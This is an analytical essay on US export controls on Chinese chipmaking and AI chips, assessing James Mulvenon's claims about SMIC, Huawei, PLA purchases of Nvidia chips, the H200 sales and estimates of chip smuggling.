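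According to Whalen's *US mulls cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer*, their August 2020 report said that SMIC had helped CETC, the state-owned developer of military electronics, test new manufacturing technologies, and had used CETC technologies in its own production. This is stronger evidence than a defense university's paper that mentions an SMIC chip, because a company knows whom it is running tests with. But CETC also has civilian businesses, so the tie does not prove that SMIC made anything for a weapon.

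An independent analyst had also noticed military ties, and told Barrett that Datang Telecom, a PLA supplier, was a major SMIC shareholder with a seat on its board.

Mulvenon's role in the report is less clear than some accounts suggest. The summary by CIRA, the SOS International (SOSi) research center he headed, credits "CIRA analysts" without naming anyone. Layton credited the findings to Mulvenon and a team of some 30 linguists. The report is best described as his team's work. According to SOSi's *China Aims to Dominate Flash Memory* (2021), the company's next chip report, on the memory maker YMTC, was published under his name.

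The US government changed its position on SMIC during 2020. At first, when exporters asked for "military end user" licenses to sell to SMIC, the Commerce Department told them they did not need them, according to The Standard's *Chips are down as US imposes curbs on SMIC*. In early September the Pentagon said it was considering a blacklisting. SMIC replied that it had complied with every law since its founding (*Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation Responses to Media on the U.S. Government's Consideration*, 2020), and it continued to deny any military ties. Later that month Commerce began requiring licenses for certain equipment. In December the Pentagon put SMIC on its list of Chinese military companies, according to the corporate-data firm Sayari, and BIS added it to the Entity List on December 18.

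BIS named no outside source when it announced its decision, and the Trump administration had been listing Chinese technology companies since 2018. Mulvenon's influence is easier to document in a later case. In a December 2025 letter about additions to the Pentagon's list, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited two of his reports on the Chinese biotechnology group WuXi.

The SMIC listing left an important gap. The presumption of denial at 10 nanometers and below covered only items "uniquely required" for such chips, in the US Department of Commerce's words. Many machines can make both older and newer chips, so they are not uniquely required for the newer ones. Mulvenon had described this weakness in 2018, in which a control based on a product's features lets a nearly equivalent product through.

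### Did the Huawei and Fujian Jinhua listings work?

Mulvenon wrote in 2021 that two cases were a "clear demonstration" that export controls are effective "when certain conditions are met". The cases were the listing of Huawei, together with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and the 2018 listing of Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned memory-chip maker. He did not name the conditions, but the Huawei case suggests that one is control over foreign factories. Huawei could still buy chips made abroad after its 2019 listing, but the expanded rule of 2020 cut off much of that supply.

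The controls hurt Huawei, whose reported revenue fell by nearly 29 percent in 2021, though this was partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. Despite the controls, Huawei released a phone in August 2023 with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, a more advanced chip than the 2020 listing was supposed to allow. Both Chinese companies were still years behind. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had reached the 7-nanometer generation in 2018, and weeks after Huawei's launch Apple began selling a phone with a 3-nanometer chip.

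Washington had also kept licensing sales to both companies. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo" and that Huawei could still buy technology below the level of 5G and cloud computing, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Spars Over China Export Controls*. Shilov, in *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China*, blamed such licenses for letting both companies thrive. Mulvenon could fairly say that nobody had tried the full policy he recommended, but in that case he was too quick to call the results clear in January 2021.

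Fujian Jinhua looks like the better example of effectiveness, because the company soon lost the American equipment and support it needed and halted its plans to make DRAM, a common type of memory. It is less clear whether the company had done anything illicit. Prosecutors accused it of conspiring to steal secrets from the American memory maker Micron. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, but a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024 after a non-jury trial.

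The acquittal does not make the listing improper, because BIS needs only a reasonable belief that a company poses a significant risk. One of its stated reasons was that Jinhua's plans threatened the long-term viability of American memory suppliers. So the case shows that a listing can cripple a young company that depends on American machines, but it does not support Mulvenon's further claim that controls worked against "illicit Chinese behavior". The listing also did not keep China out of the DRAM business, which another Chinese company, CXMT, went on to enter.

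McGuire argues that listing companies one at a time cannot keep pace with China's rapid construction and complicated corporate structures. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to solve this by extending the Entity List to more than 20,000 additional companies. The Wire China (2025) says this put the list at the center of a sudden deterioration in relations. Washington suspended the extension for a year that November as part of a trade truce.

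### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics of the controls think they help the Chinese industry they are supposed to hold back. A Chinese chipmaker with a free choice will usually buy the better foreign machine, so local toolmakers don't get the orders that would help them improve. A ban gives them those orders and deprives American toolmakers of revenue that would have funded their next generation of machines. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) made this case, particularly against controls on older equipment, and urged Washington to advance the technological frontier instead.

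The usual reply is that China had decided on self-reliance long before, since Made in China 2025 dates from 2015, four years before the Huawei listing. Mulvenon has argued both sides. In the 2021 essay he wrote that China was "responding to these U.S. measures with a renewed emphasis on technology independence". In 2022 he told senators that blaming the United States for decoupling reversed cause and effect, because China had always kept foreign investors out of areas such as telecommunications services. Both statements can be true if China already had the goal and American pressure made it urgent. Dewey Murdick's testimony at the same hearing fits that reading. He described a Chinese state-run newspaper's 2018 list of nearly three dozen technologies in which China felt exposed to foreign sanctions. Washington temporarily cut off the Chinese equipment maker ZTE the same year.

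Defenders of the controls mostly claim that the controls buy time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, said China was racing to build every part of a chip industry, and that controls "are not a panacea, but they have bought us some time". Nikakhtar said companies could make up revenue lost in China by investing at home and in allied markets, but she gave no figures at the 2022 hearing.

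Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls. Still, the critics' argument is probably strongest for older equipment, where Chinese suppliers are close enough to take over the orders, and weakest for the most advanced lithography, where even heavy spending takes many years to produce a substitute. This favors narrower controls than Mulvenon's call to use "the full range" of them implies. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) also recommends targeted restrictions, together with sustained investment in American innovation, and concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

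## Does the Chinese military depend on American AI chips, as he says?

On December 2, 2025, Mulvenon applied his case for export controls to AI chips. He told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that the Chinese military was already using American chips, and that selling China more of them would not keep it dependent on the United States.

### The 2025 testimony

The Chinese military (PLA) wants to change from an "informatized" force, which runs on computers and networks, to an "intelligentized" one, which uses AI to make those networks work much faster (Mulvenon, 2025). Officers in an informatized headquarters interpret data from drones and radars, while in an intelligentized one, software would sort the data, pick out targets and suggest what to do. Mulvenon said the PLA is building the command systems of "its entire military" around AI, which takes vast numbers of chips. The PLA believes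 these systems will be critical to defeating the "strong enemy", meaning the United States.

He then said Western executives are wrong to claim that the PLA doesn't need American AI chips or can't rely on them. By his account, the PLA designs American technology into its systems mainly because it performs better and uses less power than Chinese equivalents, even though Beijing has told the military to buy Chinese. He also thought press reports of smuggling undercut the claim that the PLA can't get a steady supply of the most advanced chips in "production level quantities".

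Mulvenon's last argument was that the United States cannot "addict" China to the American technology stack, the layers of chips, software and services on which AI systems run. He said Beijing intends to replace Nvidia with Huawei and the Dutch lithography company ASML with a Chinese toolmaker, SMEE. He compared AI chips to solar power, where American companies bet that China would stay dependent on their supply chain. Instead, China used planning, subsidies, regulation and theft to push them out of its market, and then undercut them everywhere else. He proposed much the same remedies as in 2021: enforcing the existing controls, working with allies and planning industry nationally.

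The statement attributes its claims about the PLA to "authoritative open sources" without naming any. Mulvenon's other available remarks from this period don't identify them either. MeriTalk, a news site, quoted two other witnesses in its report on the hearing but not him. Two weeks earlier he spoke on a panel about AI on the battlefield at a think-tank conference, Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge* (2025), but the event page has only the program. Other researchers have published the kind of records he presumably relied on.

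### How the PLA uses AI

The fullest public evidence comes from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They have analyzed thousands of AI-related documents in which PLA units ask companies for bids. In August 2025, one unit wanted a system built on a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others asked for DeepSeek models to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to run "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent penetration" capabilities.

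Chinese arms makers advertise similar products. A Reuters review that TechCentral carried in October 2025 described the Norinco P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers an hour.

So Mulvenon is right that the PLA wants AI for a very wide range of jobs. His claim that it is rebuilding the command of its entire military around AI is harder to confirm. McFaul and Bresnick describe a force that is "experimenting", and a request for bids doesn't show that a system entered service. Some PLA leaders may also have doubts. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a summary of an article by CSET researchers, refers to a "distrustful general staff".

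The same documents show a kind of dependence that Mulvenon didn't mention. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs used American-designed chips to train many of the models the PLA is requesting. The PLA can therefore benefit from Nvidia's chips even if its own purchases are stopped.

### What the purchase records show

In 2020 the dependence looked nearly complete. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published that year, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei. But 97 chips is a very small sample, and the military may buy Chinese chips without publishing the records.

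The largest later study supports Mulvenon's claim that the PLA kept trying to buy American chips after Washington restricted them. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a review of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. More than 540 of them named a particular chip model. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appeared in 177 records. The A800, a version Nvidia made to comply with that rule, appeared in 70. The more powerful H100 appeared in 58, and its China version, the H800, appeared in 17.

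WireScreen says the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips, but the evidence is a little weaker than that. The records include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips on the military's terms but not the final deliveries, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, which is too strong a claim without records of delivery. Still, so many units probably wouldn't have kept buying this way for six years if the chips never came. WireScreen also sells data on Chinese companies, so it gains from interest in the subject, much as Mulvenon's employer does.

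Some of the requests specify a use. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100 chips and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling.

These examples are mostly servers for laboratories and cyber units, not weapons or command systems with American chips designed into them. Military units often tried to make their purchases look domestic by putting Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur. This is the closest support for Mulvenon's wording, because it means those units planned their systems around the American chips.

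A tender that names an A100 doesn't show why the unit wants that chip. Performance is a likely reason, but a unit that already had software written for Nvidia chips would also ask for one.

It is also unclear how many chips the PLA has. WireScreen counted records, and one record can cover a single chip or thousands. The largest contract it found, from the National University of Defense Technology, was for a cluster of 474 servers at about $55 million. If every server held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of use from their documents.

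Meanwhile, the PLA has been buying more Chinese chips. Another part of the Reuters review, carried by The Jerusalem Post, found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. Suppliers have used Huawei chips as a selling point in winning military contracts, according to a Jamestown Foundation analysis cited by The New York Times. FDD (2026) also noted Huawei's growing share but thought the continued purchases of Nvidia chips reflected a shortage of domestic ones.

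The PLA still depends partly on foreign suppliers when it buys from Huawei. Chris Miller (2025) told the senators in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Huawei relied on South Korean memory and on processors from Taiwan, some of them smuggled, for most or all of its AI chips.

### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns and that China doesn't need them to build its military. When the WireScreen report came out, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested. He said China already makes enough chips to cover every military use, "with millions to spare".

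Nvidia gains from selling to China, but part of its argument is sound. A country that makes even a modest number of AI chips can give its military priority, and the published requests are small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That may be plenty for a military that mostly runs models others have trained, though it would severely limit a company that wants to train leading models.

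Rizzo's comparison with 100,000-chip systems is less convincing, because a unit that wants to crack passwords needs only a few good servers. Huang's claim that the PLA can't rely on American chips is also hard to reconcile with units that keep asking for them by name.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Mulvenon's. The PLA prefers American chips for some work and very probably obtains them, but nobody has shown that it would have to abandon any important system without them. The case for dependence is stronger for the civilian labs whose models the PLA uses.

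### Can China be "addicted"?

Supporters of limited sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy good Nvidia chips will write software for them and then find it hard to switch to Huawei. They also expect the sales to take orders away from Huawei, and critics of the equipment controls make a similar argument about Chinese toolmakers. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted". Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

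Even some critics of China accept part of this. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected when the administration resumed sales of one Nvidia chip. But he also proposed setting limits by comparing American chips with what China can make itself, so that US companies could "retain market share" and "shape software ecosystems", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025).

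The other witnesses at Mulvenon's hearing mostly agreed with him. Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, said the only addiction Beijing will accept is other countries' addiction to China. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with Chinese labs, so controls that leave those labs short of chips help his employer. Miller, of Tufts University and the American Enterprise Institute, and Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also favored strong controls and don't have that commercial interest.

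Allen also made the solar comparison, but more carefully, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. The United States never restricted exports of solar manufacturing equipment, and China came to dominate both the cells and the machines that make them. That counts against the idea that free access to foreign technology keeps China from building its own. But Allen added that chipmaking equipment is far more complex, which he thought was the biggest reason China had done so much better in solar. Mulvenon left out this difference. The solar case is a good guide to what Beijing wants to do to Nvidia and ASML, but the difference in complexity makes it a poor guide to how soon Beijing can do it.

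Allen also described how the memory maker YMTC, fearing future US controls, assigned more than 800 people in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant controls applied to it yet. No president can credibly promise that later presidents will keep selling, although a supporter of sales could argue that Washington caused the company's fear. Allen concluded that no American policy would persuade China to give up its goal of self-reliance, and that Washington should make that goal as expensive as possible to reach.

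### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration's decisions soon provided a partial test of the addiction argument. In April 2025 it had blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules, but it reversed itself in July. In December, the month Mulvenon testified, it also approved the more powerful H200. David Feith, a critic of the change, described these decisions to Congress. MeriTalk reported that the H200 would be sold to "approved customers" and that the US government would take a 25 percent cut. Two days after the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Pete Ricketts, and its senior Democrat, Chris Coons, had tried to prevent such sales by introducing a bill to write the existing limits into law, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025).

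Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August China let the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200 deliveries under case-by-case import licenses. Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

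Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. In November, shortly after Huang's departure, the company said it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

These events strongly support Mulvenon's claim that Beijing does not want to be addicted to American chips. A government that wanted to rely on them would have taken all it could get. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

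Chinese companies, by contrast, spent $2.4 billion on the chips in one quarter when their government allowed it, and others pay smugglers well above the list price. Lutnick was talking about developers, many of whom do seem attached to Nvidia. But Beijing can overrule them through import licensing, so their attachment gives Washington much less leverage than he suggested.

### How much smuggling is there?

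When Mulvenon refers to "production level quantities," he claims both that large numbers of chips enter China illegally and that the PLA can get them.

The evidence for large-scale smuggling has grown since he testified. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI computing power. Its 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

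Epoch AI, a research group, reached its figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some claims might be false and some chips might not have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. The two methods gave reasonably close medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, but both rely partly on the same news reports.

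Two cases account for nearly 90% of the chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China, though Epoch thinks other passages imply that at least half of the total did. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. By comparison, the plea deal in a case involving another company, Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s.

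Trade statistics are another way to check for smuggling, without relying on prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Miller disagreed with Mulvenon at the hearing. He expected substantial smuggling to continue but saw no evidence that it was large enough to affect the strategic balance, and he thought it implausible that smugglers could supply vast data centers. Epoch's later estimate, a third of China's computing power, is more than his testimony suggests. But smuggling can matter a great deal to Chinese labs and still leave China far behind, because the same 660,000 is only about 3 percent of the world's total, roughly what one American company, xAI, had at the time.

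The second half of Mulvenon's claim has much less support, because these estimates don't separate out the PLA. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS says the true volume is almost certainly higher, but 56 chips is far below production quantities.

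### Failing controls or weak enforcement?

If the PLA can already get the chips it wants, the purpose of the controls is open to question. Mulvenon answers that Washington has not really tried them, and he called for "actual implementation" of the rules it already had.

The records give him some support, since the controls made American chips harder to buy. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research center, had to relist some bids for American chips in another form after the 2022 and 2023 rules. Costello estimated that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by using shell companies. Better enforcement would presumably make the chips even harder to get, particularly for smugglers who need to move thousands of servers through a few countries.

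But better enforcement of the existing rules would not have stopped all of the access, because some of it was legal. Chinese customers could generally rent advanced American chips in data centers outside China. A former State Department official told The New York Times that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips after the Trump administration dropped Biden-era limits on global chip sales. The administration said on May 31, 2026, that such sales needed a license. At the 2025 hearing, Chhabra asked Congress to restrict remote access, which Mulvenon did not mention in his statement.

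Small military purchases are probably the hardest to stop. A unit that needs four servers can buy them from a Chinese reseller, who breaks no Chinese law by selling them. It can also rent computing time, as the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force did under a $2.8 million agreement with the Chinese company Paratera. If the data center is already in China, no chip has to cross a border. Export controls work better against a lab that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, so the best military argument for them may be that they slow the development of civilian models the PLA adopts.

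This also weakens the objection to the controls that licensed sales would do little extra harm because the PLA can already get chips. Those sales would mostly supply the civilian labs, in quantities that smugglers may not be able to match.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed part of the legal gap. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data center is, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends license requirements to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Mulvenon had wanted BIS to lead a broader economic strategy, but BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written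 the rule. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, Technopolis News reported.
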